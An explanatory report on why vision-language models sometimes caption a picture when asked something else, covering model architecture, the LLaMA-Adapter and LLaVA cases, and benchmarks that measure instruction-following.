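# When vision-language models describe the picture instead of answering the question

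## How a picture enters a language model, and what counts as failing to answer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes pictures as well as text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about what a camera shows. The user normally supplies a picture and an instruction, meaning a written question or request. One way these models fail is by describing the picture whatever the instruction was, so that a user who asks what to cook for dinner gets a caption.

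The fault drew comment in 2023, when research groups were building open models by joining a pretrained vision network to a pretrained language model with fairly little new training. It has no settled name in the research literature, so this report uses *image-dominated answer* for an output that describes the picture and would be much the same whatever the instruction.

### From pixels to words

The usual design has three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

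The vision encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Vo's textbook on these models, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describes the common method. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, and then passes the vectors through several layers, where each takes in information from the others. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a picture of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid of patches, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256.

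A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It has its own vector, called an embedding, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the encoder's vectors have a different length and a different geometry. A trained component called the connector converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose connector is a single matrix W. If Z is the encoder's output, the language model receives W·Z. The picture is then a run of extra vectors in the same sequence as the words. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

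The language model then does what it does with any text, which is to predict the next token, append it, and predict again. Write x for the picture, q for the instruction and y for the output, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of a whole output is a product:

p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) · p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, q, y₁, y₂) · …

This formula does not require the model to use q. Good training makes the model use it, but a model whose next-token probabilities hardly change with the instruction still fits the formula.

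Some designs add the picture in a different way. Vo describes cross-attention, in which extra layers let the text positions use the picture's vectors without putting those vectors in the sequence of words. The early model LLaMA-Adapter combined the picture with a few learned vectors in its upper layers.

### Attention as a fixed budget

Each position in the row holds one picture vector, one token of the instruction, or one token of the answer so far. Attention lets a position take in information from itself and the positions before it. The model scores each of these positions, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The position then receives a mix of their vectors in those proportions. The model repeats this many times in every layer.

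Since the attention weights sum to one, more weight on the picture leaves less for the instruction and the answer so far. In *LLaVA-Mini*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) count 576 picture positions for one image in a widely used encoder. The request "Write a three-item shopping list for a vegetarian dinner" has nine words. If each word takes one position and all scores are equal, the picture has 576 of the 585 positions and gets 98.5% of the weight. For the nine words to get half the weight, each would need a score about 4.16 higher than a picture position's, because e to the power 4.16 is about 64, the ratio of 576 to nine.

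Trained models learn to give more weight to the instruction. In the LLaVA models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the picture got much of the weight in the early layers, but over 80% went to the instruction positions in the deeper layers. So having more picture positions than instruction positions does not by itself make a model neglect the instruction, at least if the model is decently trained.

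Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to what a model uses. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that in eight recent models the picture's share of attention peaks within the first few tens of answer tokens and then declines, but they caution that the weights may not measure causal contribution. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, give the same warning, and they tested dependence directly by cutting attention links to the picture. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave short direct answers to counting questions, cutting the links from the answer positions did not measurably reduce its accuracy, as long as the question positions could draw on the picture first. Presumably the relevant content had already moved into the question positions. A low weight on the picture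 late in an answer therefore doesn't show that the model isn't using the picture, and by the same reasoning a high weight on the instruction doesn't show that the model is following it.

### What training changes and what it leaves alone

A model's weights, in a separate sense of the word, are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often freeze some of them, keeping their existing values fixed, while training the rest. This lowers the cost of training, and a language model with frozen weights cannot lose what it has already learned.

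An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a language model whose weights stay fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular kind. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) offers LoRA adapters for three existing vision-language models.

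A builder can go further and train only the connector. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training a connector with 50 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many. They note that this is the older method, and that most current vision-language models come from training the encoder and the language model together.

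The data matter as much as the choice of weights. Caption training teaches a model to write the short description paired with each picture, while instruction tuning teaches it to respond suitably to varied instructions. Liu and colleagues used both to train LLaVA, starting with captions. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned pictures, each with a randomly chosen request to describe the picture briefly. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples: 58,000 from conversations about pictures, 23,000 detailed descriptions, and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning.

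### One photograph, four outputs

Take a photo of a market stall. A man in a green apron stands behind crates of aubergines, tomatoes and cucumbers. The instruction is "Write a three-item shopping list for a vegetarian dinner", and the user expects one item per line. Here are four things a model might write, with line breaks shown as slashes:

- "Aubergines / tomatoes / basil". A proper answer.
- "A man in a green apron stands behind a market stall with crates of vegetables." A description given instead of an answer.
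- "Aubergines / tomatoes / courgettes", where the model took the cucumbers for courgettes. A proper list with a misperceived item.
- "You could roast the aubergines with tomatoes and scatter some basil on top." A good answer in the wrong format.

Only the description is an image-dominated answer. The courgette list follows the instruction but misreads the picture. The roasting advice addresses what the user was after but doesn't give the list they asked for.

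Researchers mostly count wrong answers or broken format rules, and neither count isolates descriptions. An accuracy test marks down a description like any other wrong answer, and a format checker fails it like any other response that breaks the rules. Lee and colleagues report that on questions involving several pictures, the scoring program could extract no answer from 44.5% of GLM-5.2's responses, against 1.7% when the model got the same questions without pictures. The pictures clearly affected the responses, but a response with no extractable answer could be a description or a chain of reasoning that never stopped, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between them.

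Real outputs are also harder to classify than invented ones. Liu and colleagues showed several models a photo of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi and asked what was unusual about it. BLIP-2, an earlier model with a frozen language model, wrote that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. OpenFlamingo, another early open model, wrote that the man was drying his clothes on the hood of his car. Liu and colleagues classified both replies as describing the picture instead of following the instruction. That seems fair for BLIP-2, though sitting on the back of a cab is also unusual. The OpenFlamingo reply seems closer to the courgettes example, because it names something unusual but gets the details wrong.

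A model can also fall back on description when it cannot see what the question is about. In *Text as Images* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023), LLaVA-1.5-13B was given a picture with a question printed on it and a typed instruction asking what text the image contained. The model described a man in a church pew with a teddy bear on his back. This is a clear case of describing instead of answering, but the model had trouble reading printed text in general, so it may have followed the instruction as well as it could.

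### A check in two directions

These cases each include only one instruction. If BLIP-2 had also written about the man on the yellow cab when asked for the colour of the car behind it, we could safely conclude that it was describing the picture instead of answering the question.

The formal version says why. Vo writes captioning as the probability of a text given an image, and question answering as the probability of an answer given an image *and a question*. An image-dominated model has the second job and does the first:

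p(y | image, instruction) ≈ p(y | image)

The right-hand side, p(y | image), can stand for the model's average behaviour on that picture over all the instructions users might send. To make "≈" precise, we can measure the gap between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. If the gap between the two sides is at most ε for every instruction, then the output distributions for any two instructions are at most 2ε apart, since each is within ε of the same average. Conversely, if the output distributions for any two instructions are at most δ apart, each is within δ of the average. We can therefore test the definition without computing p(y | image), by changing the instruction while keeping the picture fixed and checking whether the output changes.

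An output that stays the same when the instruction changes is not enough to show that a model is describing the picture instead of answering. A model that replies "Sorry, I can't help with that" to everything also satisfies p(y | image, instruction) ≈ p(y | image), but it describes nothing. The check therefore also involves keeping the instruction fixed, changing the picture, and seeing whether the output changes.

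| Output changes with the instruction? | Output changes with the picture? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses both |
| No | Yes | Image-dominated, if the output is a description |
| Yes | No | The model answers from the text alone |
| No | No | A stock reply |

The check depends on choosing suitable pairs of inputs. "Describe this photo" and "What is in this photo?" should get the same output, so they make a poor pair. A better partner for the shopping list request is "Name the capital of Peru", because a sentence about a man in a green apron is clearly a wrong answer to it. The pictures also need to be chosen carefully. "Lentils, onions, rice" is a reasonable vegetarian shopping list whatever the stall sells, so getting the same list after changing the picture shows little unless the user asked for things sold at the stall. Models often choose their words partly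 at random, so a tester should also run the same input several times to learn how much the output varies on its own.

Each item in *NaturalBench*, a set of test questions from 2024, has two pictures and two questions, and the right answers alternate. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) explains that this prevents a model from scoring well by giving the same answer to every question.

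One could also remove an input instead of swapping it. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) classified test items by running them with both inputs, with the picture only, with the text only, and with neither. But removing the instruction is an imprecise way to diagnose a model, because describing a picture is a sensible response when there is no instruction, and a fault only when an instruction asks for something else.

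### The opposite fault

Far more research concerns models that answer from the text and neglect the picture. In these cases p(y | image, instruction) stays close to p(y | instruction), the reverse of the formula above. In *BUZZY*, Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) compared each model's probabilities with and without the picture on multiple-choice questions, where the output is a single letter and the whole distribution is easy to write down. With the picture, the probabilities tended to stay closer to the text-only distribution when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

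How well a model can do without the picture depends on the questions. GLM-5.2 with its added connector scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a collection of college-level questions with pictures, and 42.3% on the same questions without the pictures, where random guessing would give 12.2%. The six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, correctly answered 40 to 69% of a set of basic questions with the picture and only 5 to 9% without it. A high score on questions like those in MMMU-Pro is therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture. It is better evidence against image-dominated answers, because a model that only described the picture would rarely choose the right option.

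Obeying words written inside a picture is a separate matter. When a typed instruction conflicted with one written in the picture, the six models in *Render Before Reading* (2026) were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the typed one.

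## What the builders of early adapter models saw

In March and April 2023, several groups released open vision-language models, and two of their papers mention models that described pictures when asked for something else. The fuller account is about LLaMA-Adapter and comes from its own team. The model's design is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show how the picture could interfere with instruction-following.

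### Ten learned vectors and a gate

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) built *LLaMA-Adapter* on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. LLaMA continues text, so when given a question, it may answer or it may list more questions. Researchers at Stanford had already trained it to follow instructions by updating all its weights on 52,000 instructions with suitable responses, and called the result Alpaca. Zhang and colleagues used the same 52,000 examples but froze LLaMA and trained only 1.2 million new parameters, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

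Almost all of these parameters are *adaptation prompts*, which are vectors of the same length as LLaMA's word vectors rather than text. After training, they stay the same for every user and every question. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and each of the top 30 has its own ten vectors, placed before the words. Each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so the total is 30 × 10 × 4,096 = 1,228,800. The word positions take in information from these vectors through attention, which makes the model answer questions instead of just continuing the text.

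Untrained vectors in 30 layers of a working model would disrupt it badly at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a gate, g, on the prompts' share of attention. Let s₁ to s₁₀ be the attention scores of the ten prompts and t₁ to tₘ the scores of the m word positions. The weights are

[ g · softmax(s₁, …, s₁₀) , softmax(t₁, …, tₘ) ]

where softmax is the usual step that turns scores into weights summing to one. The gate starts at zero, so at first the prompts contribute nothing and the model behaves exactly like LLaMA. Training then moves g away from zero as the prompts become useful. Each attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer) learns its own g. The gate made a big difference on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, some with pictures. Validation accuracy was 83.85% with the zero start and 40.77% with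 a random one, which is about what guessing would get.

LLaMA-Adapter applies separate softmaxes to the prompts and the words, so the weights on the words always sum to one. In an ordinary attention layer, the picture can directly take attention away from the user's words, but that was not the cause of whatever later went wrong with LLaMA-Adapter.

### One vector for the whole picture

To let the model take pictures, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a vision encoder from OpenAI, to summarise each picture at several scales. They joined the summaries together, and a small trained network projected the result into a single vector, I, as long as a word vector. LLaVA, by comparison, gives its language model hundreds of vectors per picture. They then added I, element by element, to every adaptation prompt in all 30 layers:

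pᵢ → pᵢ + I, for i = 1, …, 10

It follows from the equations that adding I to all ten prompts does not change their relative attention weights within that layer, a₁ to a₁₀. The model scores each prompt by multiplying its vector by a matrix and comparing the result with the position that is attending. Both steps are linear, so adding I shifts all ten scores by the same amount. A softmax is unaffected by a common shift, which multiplies every exponential and their total by the same factor.

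What does change is the information that the prompts pass on. If V is the matrix that produces this information, the prompts' contribution to a position becomes

g · (a₁Vp₁ + … + a₁₀Vp₁₀ + VI)

The weights a₁ to a₁₀ sum to one, so VI has a total weight of one. The first ten terms carry the learned instruction-following and the last carries the picture. The model adds all the terms and scales the sum by a single gate, g, so lowering g to weaken the picture would weaken the instruction-following just as much.

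The picture term also has no attention weight of its own. In a model like LLaVA, a position can give more weight to the patches that matter for the question. Here each head adds the same g · VI at every position, whatever the user asked, so later computation has to relate the picture to the question.

Suppose training makes VI very large. The instruction-following terms keep their size when it is added, but LLaMA rescales its vectors to a standard size before each further step, so a large picture term makes everything else relatively small. As a rough illustration that ignores the word's own vector, suppose the instruction-following part has length 1 and the picture part has length 10, at right angles to it. Rescaling their sum to length 1 shrinks the instruction-following part to about 0.1.

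The user's words would still be in the sequence, with their full attention weight, but the model would lose its learned tendency to treat them as a request.

None of this showed up in the first tests. A text-only LLaMA-Adapter scored 78.31% on ScienceQA, and the version with pictures scored 85.19%. But Zhang and colleagues had trained that version on ScienceQA itself, where every question calls for one of the listed options, so the model never had to work out from the instruction what kind of response to give.

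### After training on captions

A month later, a team that included seven of the nine original authors published *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to know whether the model could handle open-ended requests about pictures. They trained it on COCO captions, which are short descriptions of everyday photographs written by people. The model produced only short captions, in response to set prompts such as "Generate caption for this image". It could not adapt to open-ended instructions, such as questions that called for reasoning about the picture. The team attributed this to the visual features, which tended to "dominate the adaptation prompts".

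The captions were decent. For a street scene the model wrote "A group of people waiting to board a bus", and for a cartoon, "A mouse and a duck in a body of water". The improved second model, V2, did worse on the cartoon, describing two men fishing and a yellow labrador. Gao and colleagues kept the original caption-trained model, LLaMA-Adapter, as a component. When V2 is given extra help with a picture, by default LLaMA-Adapter writes a caption and passes it to V2 as text.

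These samples, though, are weaker evidence of image-dominated answers than the diagnosis is, because they come from a comparison of captioning, where a caption is the right response. Gao and colleagues say the model failed on other instructions, but they don't print any caption it gave in place of an answer or count how often this happened. There isn't much reason to doubt them, since they were criticising a model they had built themselves. But a reader can't tell whether the model wrote a caption every time or just often enough to be useless as an assistant.

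The cause is harder to determine because the paper describes the experiment in two ways. In the introduction, Gao and colleagues start with a LLaMA-Adapter that already follows instructions, freeze it, and train only the projection that produces I. They report that instruction-following deteriorated rapidly. In a later section, they describe training the adapter modules as well as the projection, and they describe the visual cues as "overriding" the model's instruction-following. They may have run both experiments, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

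The explanation depends on which parts Gao and colleagues trained on the captions. If they trained only the projection, the prompts and the gate did not change, and without a picture the model would follow written instructions as well as before. The picture term must then have outweighed the instruction signal, either by growing large or by acquiring a component, common to all pictures, that pushes the output towards captions. If they trained the adapter too, the caption data could also have overwritten what the prompts had learned from the 52,000 instructions. Removing the picture would then not restore the lost ability. Testing the model on plain written instructions after the caption training would have helped to distinguish the two cases, but they did not publish such a test.

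They also write that simply mixing about 500,000 captioned pictures with 50,000 instructions can severely harm instruction-following. With ten captioned pictures for every instruction, a model that shares its parameters between both tasks gets most of its training signal from captions. V2 kept the picture away from the adaptation prompts and also trained separate parameters on each kind of data, so its better results don't show which change mattered more.

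Some evidence also counts against blaming the additive design alone. A later revision of the LLaMA-Adapter paper includes detailed answers to open-ended questions about web images. In it, Zhang and colleagues also report a score of 973 on the perception part of MME, a broad test of vision-language models, compared with 503 for LLaVA and 867 for MiniGPT-4, another early model. That version was presumably trained on broader data than COCO captions. If so, caption training caused the failure, which the shared channel had made possible.

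### Two odd pictures and sixty questions

In the other report from that spring, Liu and colleagues compared their own model, LLaVA, with BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, and wrote that the other two focus on describing the image instead of following the user's instruction. They illustrated this with two pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, one of which shows a man ironing on the back of a taxi. Unlike the other two models, LLaVA identified the ironing as unusual and explained that people normally do it at home, on a regular ironing board.

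The second picture was a joke: a tray of chicken nuggets arranged like a map of the world, under a line of text about the beauty of the earth seen from space. The instruction was to explain the meme in detail. The replies were quite different from one another:

- BLIP-2 copied out the text printed on the picture, with small changes.
- OpenFlamingo wrote "It's a picture of a chicken nugget on the International Space Station."
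- LLaVA explained that the nuggets stand for the continents and that this is the joke, but it also invented a second punchline in small print.
- GPT-4, whose reply comes from OpenAI's own report, explained that the text sets up a majestic image and the picture turns out to be mundane.

OpenFlamingo's reply is the best example here of a model describing the picture instead of answering, even though the description is wrong. BLIP-2's reply is a transcription. Neither model explained anything, so Liu and colleagues are right that both failed to follow the instruction. But the comparison includes only one question per picture for these two models, so it can't show whether their replies were image-dominated.

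Two examples show that such replies occur, but we can't estimate a rate from them. OpenAI had chosen these pictures to show off GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues were presenting their own model. Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 60 questions about 24 pictures, which included indoor and outdoor scenes, memes, paintings and sketches. A person wrote a detailed description of each picture, and a text-only GPT-4 used it to write a reference answer to each question. The same text-only GPT-4 then compared the reference answer with the model's answer. It was also given the question and the description, and it rated both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A model's final score is its rating as a percentage of the reference's.

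| Model | Conversation | Detailed description | Complex reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 19.3 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA | 57.3 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 |

LLaVA's lead is far larger than the variation between runs. BLIP-2's low scores more likely come from its very short replies, since the judge scores detailed replies higher, than from describing the picture instead of answering. A model that describes the picture whatever the instruction should do best, relative to its other scores, when the instruction asks for a description, but BLIP-2 did worst on those questions. It did best on the conversational ones, which tend to have short factual answers, and came within three points of LLaVA there. It could hardly have done that if it ignored the question.

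OpenFlamingo's scores are almost identical across the three types. This could mean that its output hardly depended on the question, or that its answers were all bad, since the rating scale starts at 1 and a score can't fall below 10.

The scores also can't establish the cause, because the three models differ in their language models, connectors and training data. One comparison, on a related set of 90 questions, avoids this problem by testing LLaVA with and without instruction tuning. It scored 85.1 with the tuning and 21.5 without it. Both tests give LLaVA some advantage, since their questions are of the same three types as its training examples and GPT-4 models wrote much of the material in both the tests and the training data. Liu and colleagues found the judge consistent when they repeated the scoring on the same answers, but they leave its robustness in other situations to future work.

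### Worked examples in the prompt

Later in 2023, Shukor, Rame and colleagues tested ten OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models in *Beyond Task Performance* (2023). Both of these open model families keep the language model frozen and add the picture through extra cross-attention layers. The models had 3 billion to 80 billion parameters, and the study tested them for several faults, including failure to follow instructions. To test instruction following, the researchers took questions from LLaVA's training data and again used GPT-4 as the judge.

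The models without instruction tuning gave short descriptions even when explicitly asked for detailed ones. Their answers to complex questions were too simple, and their conversational replies were unhelpful. A model that gives a short description when asked for a long one fails to follow the instruction, but its answer isn't image-dominated, because the user did want a description. So this study, like the sixty-question test, measured the general quality of replies, and descriptions in place of answers were at most part of what lowered the scores.

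Shukor and colleagues then put worked examples into the prompt before the real question, each with a picture, an instruction and a good response. This does not change the model's weights. The scores rose with the number of examples, and the replies became longer and richer, but the researchers concluded that overall, examples help instruction-following only slightly. They also tried two examples without the pictures. The scores were still relatively high, which they found worrying.

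This is worrying if one hoped that the examples were teaching the models to connect a picture with a question, because two pairs of text can't teach that. They can show what length and style of response the user wants, and a judge that compares each reply with an answer written by GPT-4 may well reward those. Shukor and colleagues warn that such judging is biased, and they found that the longer replies sometimes included objects that weren't there or contradicted the picture. Their captioning results give firmer evidence of a similar problem. With four examples in the prompt, 5.0% of the captions from a 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo model named an object absent from the picture. With 32 examples, 9.0% did, although the captions had become more like those written by people.

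In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues gave the models a picture, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to explain the answer. The examples in the prompt included both good and bad explanations. The failures they list include outputs that read more like a description of the picture than an explanation. They don't report how common these were.

Other results from the same study suggest that OpenFlamingo could do more than describe. The researchers gave its first version short questions about pictures, about a fifth of them absurd ones that the model should have declined to answer. With two text-only examples in the prompt, it got 35.0% right, whereas a model that described every picture would score close to zero. Accuracy rose to 43.7% when the researchers added a written instruction to keep answers short and to reply with a set word if the question was irrelevant, so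 the model was making some use of the instruction. With 32 examples in the prompt, the instruction made almost no difference (57.2% without it, 57.3% with it), presumably because the examples already made the task clear. A different instruction, to leave out any object not present in the picture, did not help, and the share of captions naming such an object went from 14.2% to 15.4%.

Whether OpenFlamingo looks like a model that only describes depends a good deal on the prompt. The gains from text-only examples suggest that its language model could still write fuller answers but needed a cue to do so. This fits an instruction signal that was weak or outweighed better than one that was overwritten. The same reasoning doesn't apply to LLaMA-Adapter. OpenFlamingo's language model stayed frozen, so caption training never changed the weights behind whatever ability it had to follow instructions.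 In LLaMA-Adapter, that ability was in the adaptation prompts, which caption training changed directly, according to one of the two accounts.

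## Tests of whether a model follows the instruction

Starting in August 2023, researchers built several larger tests of whether vision-language models do what users ask. None of the tests covered here counts descriptions separately, so to interpret the results, we need to work out how each test would score a description that ignores the request.

### Everyday requests

For *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) collected 592 requests of the kind they expected people to make in practice, covering 70 types of task such as gardening tips, home renovation and creative writing. In one, the picture shows a jeep with a slogan on its spare-wheel cover about quitting your job and buying a ticket, and the user wants a catchy title for a country song based on it. The reply "A jeep parked on a street with the top down" would describe the picture fairly but wouldn't give the user a song title.

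For each request, a person described the picture, including whatever details someone would need to answer the request. If the user asks whether a shop is accessible by wheelchair, the description covers ramps and obstacles. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from this description without seeing the picture, and Bitton and colleagues discarded the answers that human checkers marked as wrong.

Crowdworkers then compared answers two at a time and picked the better one for accuracy, helpfulness and detail, making about 5,000 judgements. They preferred LLaMA-Adapter V2's answer to the reference 27.4% of the time and LLaVA's 26.2% of the time. With about 250 comparisons for each model, that difference could easily be chance. The weakest model, PandaGPT, was preferred 10.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues designed LLaMA-Adapter V2 to keep the picture from overriding the instruction, so its place near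 the top is encouraging. But the study did not include the original caption-trained model, and an answer can lose to a good reference for many reasons besides describing the picture instead of answering the question.

In a side experiment, Bitton and colleagues gave GPT-4 ordinary captions from BLIP-2 instead of the specially written descriptions for 150 of the requests. GPT-4 answered 31% of them correctly, compared with 91% with the specially written descriptions. A general caption evidently leaves out what most of these requests need. A model that replied with only the caption would do even worse, because GPT-4 was at least using the caption to produce an answer.

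### Rules that a program can check

A more recent approach is to attach explicit constraints to each request and count how many the answer obeys. *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-IFEval, a test of 400 questions with an average of 5.1 constraints each. In the 300 "compose-level" questions, the constraints concern the text of the answer. For example, a user might want a short inspirational caption that begins with "Inspiration is...", includes a metaphor and addresses the reader as "you". The other 100 questions are "perception-level" and have a fixed right answer, such as the letters still visible on a poster once its right half is covered.

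Ding and colleagues score the constraints in three ways. A program checks whatever it can count, such as the number of words. A language model judges simple matters of content, such as whether the answer uses a certain word or a synonym. For tone, style and role-play, the tested model answers a second time with the constraint deleted from the prompt. The language model then judges whether the original answer fits the constraint better.

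The third method resembles one half of the two-way check because it changes only the instruction. A model dominated by the image would write much the same description both times and fail. But Ding and colleagues use this method only for constraints that are hard to judge directly, and they combine its result with the others in the overall score.

In April 2025, GPT-4o had the highest score, 64.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was next among the larger models, with 61.7%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 50.8%, and the much smaller LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 31.6%. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on the compose-level questions but only 44.0% on the perception-level ones.

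A model that only described pictures would do badly on this test because its descriptions would miss the opening phrase and the metaphor. It would not score zero, since they would satisfy some constraints by luck, such as a limit of 60 words. A low score is weak evidence that a model only describes pictures, because a model can also score low by writing good inspirational captions that slightly exceed the word limit.

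A model can also miss an instruction because it came much earlier in the conversation. In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) scattered rules about answer format through long conversations about pictures. When they repeated all the rules at the end of the input, the share that the models followed rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The models could evidently follow many of the rules they had missed, but had failed to retrieve them.

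### Passing without the picture

In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (January 2026) objected that a model can satisfy MM-IFEval's textual constraints without looking at the picture. In their example, the user asks the model to imagine being the photographer and explain why it captured this moment. The constraints include a title, exactly three paragraphs and the style of a personal journal. When the researchers removed the picture, the model still wrote a journal entry, about finding a moment of stillness in busy city streets, and they judged that it fully satisfied the constraints. That seems a little generous, because the entry as printed appears to lack the bulleted lists that the user also wanted. But the objection holds, because none of the constraints depends on what the photograph shows.

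It applies to the 300 compose-level questions but not to the 100 perception-level ones, which a model can't reliably answer without seeing the picture. It also concerns the opposite fault, neglect of the picture. Constraints unrelated to the picture help catch image-dominated answers, because a description of a market stall is unlikely to begin with "Inspiration is...".

He and colleagues built VC-IFEval, a test with 300 items in which the constraints depend on the picture. The ten kinds of constraint include position, colour and texture, counting, printed text and mood. One example is to describe only the objects in the upper-right quarter of the picture.

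The scoring has two parts. GPT-4o first judges whether the answer satisfies the constraints, which gives a constraint-following score, CFA. The tested model then answers again without the picture, and a judge compares the two answers to decide whether the picture made a difference. This gives an image influence score, IIS. Over N items, the final score is the average of the two parts:

S = (1/2N) · Σ (CFAᵢ + IISᵢ)

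Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 67.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 57.3% and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B 50.1%. He and colleagues checked the judging by having people review 400 examples from their training data. The reviewers agreed with 90% of the judgements on constraints and 92% of the comparisons.

This formula gives a surprising amount of credit to image-dominated answers. In the comparison, the judge decides whether the picture had a substantive influence on the answer, and is told to say yes if the first answer contains visual details that the second lacks or gets wrong. A plain description would nearly always pass. A model that described every picture and satisfied no constraints would therefore score (0 + 1)/2, or about 50%. It would probably do better, because many of the tasks are requests for descriptions that cover particular points.

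LLaVA-NeXT's score of 50.1% is not evidence that it behaved this way, because a model that satisfied half the constraints and used the picture half the time would score about the same. Separate scores for the two parts would distinguish these cases. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues describe the comparison more strictly, as deciding whether the picture leads to better constraint satisfaction. A description that met no constraints would earn nothing under that rule, but the prompt they print is looser.

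### What a good description can earn

The older automatic measures are even easier to satisfy with a description, because they count the words an answer shares with a reference. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its common form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

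Suppose a user asks whether someone in a wheelchair could get into a shop. The reference answer is "No, there are two steps at the entrance and no ramp", which has 11 words. Here are two invented replies:

- "There are two steps at the entrance of a shop with a green door." This has 14 words and shares a sequence of seven with the reference, so it scores 14/25, or 56%.
- "Not without help, because of the stairs." This has seven words and shares only "the", so it scores 2/18, or 11%.

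The second reply answers the question and the first does not, although a thoughtful reader could work out the answer from it.

Bitton and colleagues checked how well such measures match human preferences. They took pairs of answers on which all five crowdworkers agreed and looked at how often each measure picked the same winner:

| Measure | Agreement with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, without a reference answer | 93% |
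| BERTScore | 80% |
| METEOR | 78% |
| ROUGE-L | 70% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 60% |

A coin toss would get 50%, so ROUGE-L is only halfway between a coin toss and the GPT-4 judge.

A language model is clearly the better judge, but it can be biased. The crowdworkers preferred MiniGPT-4's answers to the reference 14.7% of the time, while the GPT-4 judge preferred them only 3.4% of the time, on a larger set of comparisons. Bitton and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours answers that resemble its own, and Epstein and colleagues also found that language-model judges favour answers from the same model. Because this judge weighed correctness, relevance and fluency together, it could also give an accurate, well-written description credit for correctness and fluency even if the description didn't answer the question. When the judge has to choose between two responses, it may prefer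 such a description to a muddled attempt at an answer.

Programs avoid these biases, but they can check only what someone has written rules for. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,279 items in Chinese and English that relies entirely on such rules. An answer's score is the share of its constraints that it meets. In one item, the user wants a funny social-media post about a crowded supermarket, in four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. The program can count sentences and characters but can't tell whether the post is funny, so a flat description of the supermarket in four sentences of the right length would apparently get full marks.

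Another group of items in the same test pairs a picture of a printed task with a typed request to transcribe the text. To pass, a model must reproduce the printed text almost exactly, but models often carry out the printed task instead. Including these items lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score from 70.5% to 64.6%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's barely changed. A model that copied out any text it saw, as BLIP-2 did with the chicken-nugget meme, would pass all of these items while ignoring the typed request.

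### Scores for 2026 models

The most useful recent figures come from a test that scores rule-following and correctness separately. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) took questions about pictures from an existing test and added a rule in the system message, the text a developer places before the user's message. The rule might require the answer in a particular data format, with four coordinates marking the object's location. A model that identifies an orange but gives only two coordinates gets the answer right but breaks the rule.

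There are 2,258 combinations of question and rule. GPT-5-Mini, a language model, scores each response on whether it follows the rule and on its answer. Yeo and Kim also ran a version in which the user tells the model to ignore the rule, but that version tests which piece of text takes priority. The percentages below come from the version without this conflict.

| Model | Accuracy with no added rule | Accuracy with the rule | Followed the rule | Credit for correct answers that follow the rule |
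|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 79.4 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 83.5 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.1 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 29.7 |
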